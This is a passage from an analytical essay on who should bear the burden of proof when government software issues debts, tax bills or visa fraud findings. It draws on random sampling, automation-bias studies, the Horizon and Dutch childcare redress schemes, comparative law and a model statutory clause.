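### Forty wrong decisions out of 400

Suppose a matching program has issued 20,000 debts averaging $3,000, and another 5,000 cases are waiting. The agency draws 400 of the debts at random. Officials obtain the wage records, decide each case again and find that 40 of the debts were wrong. The estimated error rate is 40/400, or 10 percent, and the usual 95 percent interval is

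0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.10 ± 0.029

The true error rate is therefore probably between 7.1 and 12.9 percent. Among all 20,000 debts, the best estimate is 2,000 mistakes, with a plausible range of about 1,400 to 2,600.

Someone has to bear the risk that the sample is misleading. Suppose the statute allows the program to be wrong in at most 5 percent of cases. This program clearly fails. But if the officials had found only 16 mistakes, the estimate would be 4 percent and the interval 2.1 to 5.9 percent. An agency that bears the burden would not have shown that it meets the limit, because a rate above 5 percent would still be plausible. If it checked 1,600 files and again found 4 percent wrong, the interval would shrink to between 3.0 and 5.0 percent, and the agency would just pass. Bearing the burden therefore gives the agency a reason to take large samples, whereas a small sample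 would suit it better if the people with debts had to prove that the program was unreliable.

For the 5,000 waiting cases, the agency should stop issuing debts based on the program's output alone until it has fixed the fault and tested the fix on a new sample. Officials can still establish a debt from the wage records. If the people in the queue were instead waiting for a first payment, a halt would hurt them, so officials should decide those claims by hand in the meantime.

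The 20,000 existing debts are harder to deal with, because the sample shows roughly how many are wrong but not which ones. Cancelling them all would write off about 18,000 debts that people probably owe. The officials should first check what the 40 mistakes have in common. Suppose 50 of the 400 people changed jobs during the year, and 30 of the 40 mistakes are among them. Then about 2,500 of the 20,000 people changed jobs, and about 1,500 of their debts are wrong. The agency should suspend collection and reopen all 2,500 cases without waiting for anyone to ask. At $100 a file, this would cost $250,000, or about $167 for each wrong debt it found.

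The other 17,500 files would contain only about 500 mistakes. Checking them all would cost $1.75 million, or $3,500 a mistake, which is more than the average debt. The agency would do better to write to the people in these files, tell them what the sample found and offer a fresh decision to anyone who asks, with no deadline and with the burden of proof on the agency.

The sample also affects what the agency can prove at a hearing. For people who changed jobs, the program's output is wrong about 60 percent of the time. Even if 90 percent of all the debts are right, the output cannot show that one of these people more likely than not owes the debt.

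### Checking the people who check

The officials who decide the sample make mistakes too. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, US government auditors found that judges in disability cases allowed between 37 and 82 percent of typical claims, depending on the judge. If one such judge disagreed with a program, it would be hard to know which was wrong. Two officials should therefore decide each sampled case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. That would be too expensive for 20,000 files, but for 400 it might cost about $80,000, compared with $60 million in debts.

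An agency can also run a checking program that corrects few errors. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, had expert lawyers review a random sample of draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in a set of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the Board.

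The researchers blame the Board's "accuracy" target, because reviewers who found more errors would have lowered the published figure. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a longer account of the same program by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the program mainly to reassure Congress. The Board later reported that 94 percent of its decisions in 2018, when its output rose by 62 percent, were accurate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* disputes that accuracy figure. An outside body should therefore choose the sample and define what counts as an error.

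### Is one central program easier to correct?

Caputo argues that moving decisions from thousands of officials to one or a few AI systems would make errors easier to measure and correct. If one official among thousands has an odd prejudice, reversing one decision may not change that official's habits, and will do little to change how other officials decide. But if a court orders an agency to improve a shared algorithm, every later case benefits. Coglianese and Lai (2022) had similarly argued in *Assessing Automated Administration* that fixing a shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large workforce.

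Being able to correct an error across many cases is an advantage of automation, but it only helps future cases, since changing the code does not refund debts people have already paid. A central program also spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections. Robodebt and MiDAS were both centralised, but nobody was required to measure their errors.

If an agency documented its system, tested it and had an independent body verify the results, Caputo would have courts presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger would then have to identify a specific flaw. This gives agencies a good reason to pay for testing, but someone with a $3,000 debt cannot easily find a flaw that professional auditors missed. The presumption should therefore cover only the kinds of case the auditors tested. If they never looked separately at people who changed jobs, the agency should still have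 to prove that the program works for those people.

The best reason for caution, given in *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024), is that agencies may avoid useful new tools if courts demand heavy validation of software while accepting officials' judgment on trust. The disability judges show how unreliable that judgment can be. But random sampling can be used to check officials' decisions as well as programs', and the 1973 recommendation was written for human decisions. If the program makes fewer mistakes in the sample than the officials do, the agency has a strong case for using it.

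### Does a human signature prove anything?

Agencies often answer criticism of a program by saying that a person approves every decision. How much that review helps depends on how many of the program's mistakes the person catches. If the program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch 30 percent of the mistakes, 7 percent of the final decisions are still wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. These were specialists looking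 at the original images, while a benefits officer often has less information to work with.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found more encouraging results in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence that people don't defer more to computers than to experts, though they may defer too much to both.

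Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the radiologists. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had taken the calls and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score. Engstrom notes that the county also withholds the scores from the caseworkers who visit homes, so that the caseworkers' judgment stays independent.

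A tool can also improve decisions without anyone catching its mistakes. In a randomised trial, American child welfare workers could see risk scores for some children but not for others. The children whose scores they could see had 29 percent fewer hospital stays for injuries. The workers investigated about the same share of families in both groups. This result is a good reason to give officials such scores, but it does not show that a particular score is reliable because an official signed off on it.

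An agency that relies on human review should have to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. It could slip 100 files with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Caputo suggests monitoring how quickly officials approve recommendations and how often they reject them. Speed is useful evidence, since nobody can read a file in ten seconds. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because reviewers rarely have anything to reject if the program is nearly always right, so the agency would still need the planted files to tell whether reviewers are catching mistakes.

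### Quashing the Horizon convictions

Parliament removed the burden of proof from victims most completely for the sub-postmasters convicted on Horizon's figures. Under the ordinary procedure, each had to appeal. The CCRC, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, describes in *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* the years it spent investigating before the Court of Appeal quashed those convictions in April 2021. Three years later, the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions.

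On 24 May 2024, the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. The offence had to be one of dishonesty, such as theft or false accounting, allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 while the person was working in a post office that used Horizon. The Act also had to cover the prosecutor. Those convicted did not have to apply or show that Horizon had caused the shortfall.

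The Act took effect in a day, but officials still had to find out whose convictions it had quashed. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that prosecutors supplied 944 records of people who might qualify, 40 of them too incomplete to trace. By January 2026, officials had assessed or were assessing 1,002 people and had identified 611 with at least one quashed conviction, according to a minister's letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). People whose records were lost may have had their convictions quashed without knowing it.

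Conditions this simple include some people who did steal. The government accepted that risk but required people to sign a statement of innocence before receiving compensation. The conditions also exclude some people who may be innocent, because the Act does not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions or people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected. Excluding rejected appeals leaves the court's decisions in place, but it makes people who appealed early and lost worse off than people who never appealed.

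The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act did not cover Scotland, an omission that Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law* criticised. Scotland passed its own Act three weeks later. Scottish officials had assessed all 100 possible cases by February 2026. They found that the Scottish Act had quashed 64 convictions and left 35 in place, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

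Each person whose conviction Parliament quashed can take £600,000 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. According to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), this scheme had paid £319 million by July 2026, out of about £1.67 billion paid to over 13,300 Horizon claimants in total.

Individual assessment is slower and has higher legal costs relative to compensation. Courts quashed the first six convictions in December 2020, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* records that ministers did not announce interim payments of £100,000 until the following July. In that scheme, for people the courts had cleared, the government's legal costs were 26 percent of the compensation. They were 9 percent in the much larger scheme for people who had covered shortfalls but mostly had no conviction,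 according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Claims over convictions are more complicated, which probably explains part of the difference.

### The Dutch flat payment

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wronged over childcare benefit, regardless of how much the parent had lost. Parents did not have to produce the missing receipts that had led to many of the debts. Officials first checked quickly for signs of unfair treatment. For people who applied by mid-February 2021, the government aimed to pay before May.

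Unlike the sub-postmasters, the parents had to apply. Nearly 70,000 did so before applications closed at the end of 2023, far more than the government had first expected, and officials accepted somewhat more than half. The cost rose to billions of euros. A parent who had lost €5,000 and one who had lost €30,000 both received €30,000. Former partners, who had often shared the debts, were left out at first and later received €10,000.

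Parents who had lost more than €30,000 could ask a committee to assess their actual losses, and many waited years for an answer. The people the authority had harmed most therefore had to prove their losses again, while those with small losses were paid quickly.

The Dutch scheme combined debt cancellation and compensation, which are better handled separately. Cancelling a $3,000 debt by mistake costs the public at most $3,000, so an agency can do it with little evidence. Paying €30,000 to someone who was never wronged costs roughly ten times as much, and it takes staff away from the people still waiting. An agency should cancel and refund doubtful debts first, and ask for somewhat more evidence before paying additional compensation.

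### When to reopen old cases

Agencies have good reasons to treat old decisions as final, since records disappear and budgets close. Caputo warns that if a court set aside every decision a flawed system had made, millions of people might be left without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw never affected. The court may then do better to send the problem back to the agency and leave the decisions in place, unless the system has been refusing benefits to eligible people.

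The Social Security Administration once used an unpublished policy to refuse benefits to many people with mental illnesses, some of whom missed the 60-day deadline to go to court. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let them reopen their claims anyway, because they could not have known about the policy in time to challenge it. The same reasoning fits software well. The café worker had no way to learn that the program averaged her wages, so her failure to appeal is weak evidence that she accepted the debt.

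*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) examines how much an agency should spend on avoiding mistakes. An American disability claim was then worth about $30,000 on average, and the government spent less than $500 deciding each one. On those figures, getting one more case in a hundred right would justify spending 60 percent more on every decision. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because a wrong payment, like a false debt, transfers money rather than destroying it. He reasoned that mistakes about borderline claimants do the least harm and cost the most to find, so an agency could reasonably concentrate on clear mistakes.

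That supports reopening cases that share a known fault. A $2,600 bill sent to a man who owes nothing is clearly wrong, and once officials understand the fault, they can find him with a database search. The argument for reopening is much weaker when sensible officials could disagree about the result, as they often do about how disabled someone is.

A review will also find people whom the program charged too little, since averaging sometimes favours the recipient. If the agency could bill them for the difference, people would have reason to fear a letter offering to correct the agency's mistakes. The agency should collect more only if it can show that the person was dishonest.

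## Writing the allocation into law

Few agencies will test their software or reopen old debts unless a law requires it, and vague wording can defeat such a law. The regulation in *Greenwich Collieries*, for example, failed because it did not mention the burden of proof. A legislature that wants the agency to prove the café worker's debt should state who must prove each fact and what happens if they cannot.

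### Five designs

The mildest design leaves the burden of proof on the individual and gives her better help. In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* (2024), Sheehy and Ng propose that AI could approve benefit claims but would send every refusal to a human official, and that refused claimants would get an advocate by default. Claimants would get help without first having to suspect a fault. But an advocate cannot find payslips that no longer exist, and helping 10,000 people one at a time costs far more than testing the program once. However, an advocate who handles hundreds of similar cases may notice a pattern that none of the clients could see.

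Another option is to make the agency prove everything, including its reasons for refusing a first claim. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Schaffer* supports this for school plans, and Brodoff favours it in public assistance hearings. But an agency can seldom disprove a new applicant's statement that she lives alone or has no savings. Supporters can answer that if she withholds a bank statement she has, a tribunal may hold that against her. This works well when the agency is trying to recover a debt, but less well for first claims, because an agency that had to investigate every household would keep honest applicants waiting.

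Under the third design, the agency bears the burden, but if it proves that it has tested its program and disclosed how the program works, it can earn a presumption that the program is right. Caputo defends a version of this design. Critics can cite Fujitsu's standard witness statements as a warning that proving reliability may come to mean only signing a form. To prevent that, an outside body could choose the test cases, and the presumption could cover only the kinds of case tested.

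A fourth option is to vary the burden with the stakes and the type of decision, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with the standard of proof in *Addington* and *Santosky*. This reserves the most demanding proof for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. However, a $3,000 debt looks minor when assessed individually, even if the program issues 10,000 of them. Carney reports a similar criticism of laws that classify systems by risk, that they overlook small harms that add up. A legislature could partly meet this objection by counting everyone the program affects, and by setting the burden according to whether the agency is refusing a claim, stopping a payment, demanding money or alleging fraud.

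The last design gives neither side a formal burden and requires an official body to find the facts, as Lady Hale described in *Kerr*. German officials also have to investigate on their own initiative. If the investigation can't establish a fact, German courts generally rule against the side that the fact would have helped, which is in effect a burden of persuasion. A tribunal can also investigate only the cases that reach it, and Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached external review. Defenders can reply that the investigator should be able to start without a complaint. That would reach people who never appeal, but the investigator would still need a rule for cases where payslips are missing.

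### What existing laws do to the burden

The rules governments have set for automated decisions include the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the US government's memorandum M-25-21, Germany's procedural statutes and an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act. None of the provisions on automated decisions in these seven sets of rules assigns the burden of persuasion on whether someone owes a debt or qualifies for a benefit.

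| Provision | When it applies | Does it cover fixed-rule averaging? | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, articles 26 and 27 | From 2 December 2027 for benefit and visa systems | Probably not | Notice of the system's use, and a prior assessment of its effect on rights |
| AI Act, article 86 | From 2 August 2026, with some doubt | Probably not | An explanation |
| GDPR, article 22 | Since 2018 | Yes, if no human was meaningfully involved | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
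| UK Act of 2025 | Since 5 February 2026 | Yes, on the same condition | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Canadian directive | Since 2019 | Yes | An explanation, and a human decision in serious cases |
| M-25-21 | Since April 2025 | Probably not | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| German statutes | Since 2017 | Yes | Consideration of relevant facts that the program would miss |
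| Australian Privacy Act | From 10 December 2026 | Yes | A general notice in the agency's privacy policy |

Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess benefits or visa applications. Article 26 requires an agency to keep the system's logs, tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. An agency that complied with neither article would break the Act, but a tribunal would not have to treat a debt the agency claimed as unproved.

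Article 86 gives a person affected by such a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". It also entitles her to an explanation of the decision's main elements, even if an official made the decision. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after she receives the explanation, the party who ordinarily bears the burden of proof loses.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including articles 26 and 27, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that duties the amendments did not address keep their original dates. Article 86 therefore seems to have applied since August 2026. But lawmakers also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an agency could argue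 that article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

The AI Act would help few of the people described so far. Its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover Centrelink's averaging or most data matching. The preamble also keeps tax authorities' administrative systems out of the law-enforcement category of high-risk AI.

### Human review without a burden rule

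Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions with serious effects if no human takes part. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that there are exceptions, but organisations that use one must provide safeguards. A national law can create such an exception, so a benefit agency can often automate decisions with its legislature's permission. The person affected can then ask for a human reviewer and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not settle whether she must disprove the program's answer or the reviewer must justify it.

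Data protection law requires agencies to be able to show that they handle personal data properly. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers had taken data from Bulgaria's tax agency, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation in that position must prove its security was appropriate. A claimant might use the same reasoning to make an agency prove that its wage data is accurate. That would help her challenge the agency's evidence, but it would not decide who must prove the debt.

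Britain has relaxed its version of article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from generally prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes the right to meaningful human involvement unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. A claimant therefore loses one possible argument, that the agency had no permission to automate her case, but the change does not affect who must prove the facts. A statutory code of practice is due, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), and it could at least set out what records agencies should keep.

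Canada's directive and M-25-21 come closer to the third design because they require agencies to test systems before using them. Canada grades systems on four levels of likely impact, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. The American memorandum requires testing, monitoring and human oversight when AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. But both documents are instructions to officials, so a claimant who discovers that the agency skipped the test gets no presumption in her favour.

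German law permits a fully automated decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Benefits and tax have their own versions of the rule. If a taxpayer writes an explanation in a special box on her return, the return goes to an official. Tax offices that use risk-management software must also have officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns, which is a limited form of the sampling duty. When a fact remains unknown, the tax office generally bears the risk if the fact would create a tax, and the taxpayer bears it if the fact would reduce one. The automation rules don't change that division, so a German worker accused of hiding wages starts in a better position than an American one.

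### Australia's unfinished reform

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. According to Carney, the commission wanted a clear path to review, plain explanations on agencies' websites, and rules and algorithms that independent experts could access. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit the systems. Parliament has not legislated either recommendation.

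The Attorney-General's Department asked about transparency and safeguards in its November 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, but Carney objects that the paper neglected monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September. It would create a public register, require human oversight and the power to override high-risk decisions, and provide a right to fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) and *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Her summary of the bill does not mention the burden of proof.

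A register would still be useful. At least 23 agencies were using automated decisions, but only four explicitly disclosed this on their websites. From 10 December, the Privacy Act will require agencies to report that they use such systems, though Carney points out that this may not reveal how the systems work.

Parliament now requires the president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal to report systematic problems found in appeals to ministers and agencies, and an agency has three months to report what it has done about them. This addresses a weakness of the Robodebt years, when agencies could ignore tribunal rulings more quietly. But nothing guarantees that the agency will correct other cases affected by the same problem. The council responsible for considering such problems declined to hold an inquiry after the tribunal's first referral.

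A right to human review can also create a burden of proof by accident. For months, an algorithm set aged care funding and officials could not change its decisions. Kate Chaney MP writes that the government's eventual fix lets them intervene only when a result is "clearly incorrect". An older person who could show only that the result was more likely than not wrong would lose under that test, as if the law presumed the algorithm was right and required clear evidence against it. UTS (2026) warned in June that a bill on disability support would also wind back many of the protections that apply to human decisions.

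*Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether an automated decision involves discretion, and whether the program applies fixed criteria where each case needs individual judgment. The answers to these sensible questions might not have stopped Robodebt, because what someone earned in a fortnight is a question of fact, and Centrelink got it wrong for lack of evidence. The German rule on discretion has the same gap.

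### A model from product law

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 links disclosure to the burden of proof more clearly than any other legislation. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not official decisions about benefits, tax or visas.

Suppose an insulin pump uses machine learning to set doses, and a patient collapses after an unusually large one. She must normally prove that the pump was defective and caused her injury. Under article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's dosing logs. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

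Under Article 10, if the manufacturer refuses the disclosure order, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it complies but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely. She can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the model works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

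The word "likely" may cause trouble because standards of proof differ across Europe. Where courts require near certainty, showing that a defect is likely is much easier than proving it. In Ireland, civil courts already accept "more likely than not" as proof, so a patient who can show that a defect is likely may hardly need the presumption.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It concerned claims based on fault, which the Product Liability Directive does not require. A victim would generally have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care, and the court could then have presumed that this breach led to the AI system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, a court could also have presumed the breach if the defendant refused to disclose evidence. Depending on national law, the proposal might have covered purely financial losses, which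 the Product Liability Directive excludes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

Neither directive determines whether the café worker owes $3,000. In a product claim, the injured person starts with the burden of proof because she is seeking compensation, whereas here the agency is seeking the money. But a legislature can borrow the rule that a party loses an advantage in the dispute if it withholds its evidence.

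### An illustrative clause

The following clause applies that idea to the third design.

> (1) An agency that makes an automated determination against a person must prove the facts on which the determination depends, except facts that the person must prove to obtain a benefit, tax deduction or visa.
>
> (2) A tribunal must presume that the system's output is correct until the person produces evidence against it, but only if the agency proves that:
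>
> (a) within the past year, an independent body tested a random sample of the system's adverse outputs in cases of the same kind, and showed with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such outputs are wrong; and
>
> (b) before the determination, the person received the data, the rule or score, the calculation and the test results in a form the person could understand.
>
> (3) A specific account of why the output may be wrong is evidence against it, even if the person cannot identify a fault in the system.
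>
> (4) No presumption applies to dishonesty or negligence. The agency may use the output as evidence of either only if it has met the conditions in subsection (2).
>
> (5) A failure to reply does not by itself prove any fact.
>
> (6) If the agency changes the system or learns of a fault, the presumption does not apply to any affected kind of case until the system passes a new test.

The presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once the person gives a specific account, the agency must persuade the tribunal. Subsection (2)(a) requires proof of reliability, as draft Rule 707 would in American federal courts, but counts only adverse outputs. Otherwise, correct results for people the agency never accused could make a system that produces false debts appear reliable.

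Subsection (6) gives agencies a reason to fix faults. Carney recounts that the British government refused to change how universal credit treats irregular earnings, partly because rebuilding the system would cost too much. An agency could still make that choice under this clause, but it would have to prove each affected case without the presumption.

### A benefit overpayment

The agency in the café worker's case could not rely on the presumption if its program spread a yearly total across fortnights. That formula is often wrong about people with irregular shifts, so it would fail a test on them. The agency would have to find fortnightly records or drop the $3,000 claim. If the agency sent its letter to an old address, it would also fail the disclosure condition.

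Suppose the agency replaces averaging with dated payroll reports. An outside body checks 1,600 of the new debts and finds 48 wrong, an error rate of 3 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.2 to 3.8 percent, so the program passes. Another shift worker can still defeat the presumption by pointing out that the payroll report lists shifts in a fortnight when the café was shut for repairs. The agency must then persuade the tribunal that she was paid for them.

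The clause does not protect people who receive the letter and do nothing. Of 10,000 debts, about 300 would be false. If a fifth of those 300 people contested and won, 240 false debts would remain. Lowering the permitted error rate would help, but correcting the remaining mistakes without an appeal would require a duty to look for them. An agency could also define "cases of the same kind" so broadly that accurate results for salaried workers conceal mistakes about shift workers, so the independent body should choose the categories.

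### A tax mismatch

In the café worker's tax dispute, her employer's form overstated her wages, and the IRS wanted $1,200 in tax plus a $240 negligence penalty. A test that compared the program's output with the employers' forms it used would find almost no errors, so the independent body would have to check those forms against payroll and bank records.

If the program passed, the $1,200 would stand unless she responded. If she provided bank statements that fit the wages she reported, the IRS would have to persuade the decision-maker, even before the case reached court. Section 7491 shifts the burden in a similar way, but only in court and on stricter conditions. The penalty would need separate proof of negligence.

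But the clause cannot correct a false record that looks genuine. If the café's payroll records repeated the bookkeeper's mistake, a tribunal might believe them over her bank statements.

Subsection (3) also invites abuse. Anyone can ask a language model for a detailed, plausible account of why a tax notice is wrong, and the IRS might receive far more of these accounts than its staff could check. Congress could require the account to come from the taxpayer's own knowledge and penalise deliberate lies. That would discourage some false objections, though a frightened taxpayer who is unsure of her memory might also stay silent.

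### A visa fraud finding

Britain already makes the Home Office prove that a student cheated in an English test. Under the clause, the Home Office could use a voice match as evidence only if the software had been validated for that use. Educational Testing Service had not validated its software on the TOEIC, so the Home Office would have needed other proof, such as the spreadsheet that listed a second name beside some candidates.

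This would have protected innocent students from an untested accusation, but some people who cheated at centres without such records would have kept their visas. The Home Office could have reduced that risk by requiring access to the recordings and the software when it approved the test provider.

Even a successful test would not protect every innocent student. A system that was wrong in 1 to 3 percent of cases could pass, and the test would miss recordings attached to the wrong name unless it also covered the database linking recordings to names.

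The clause does least for someone applying for a first visa from abroad. An officer who distrusted her because of a database match could cite unconvincing bank statements as the reason for refusing her and not mention the match. To protect her, a legislature would have to require the officer to disclose the match, and it would also have to give an independent body the power to review the refusal.

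Some software affects people without making a decision that they can appeal. Carney describes an Australian algorithm that assigns unemployed people to different levels of employment support. They must meet the resulting requirements to receive their benefit, but the assignment does not count as a decision that a tribunal can review. The clause would not cover the assignment unless the legislature extended "automated determination" to any output that changes what a person receives or must do. Agencies would then have to test many more systems, including some whose mistakes do little harm.
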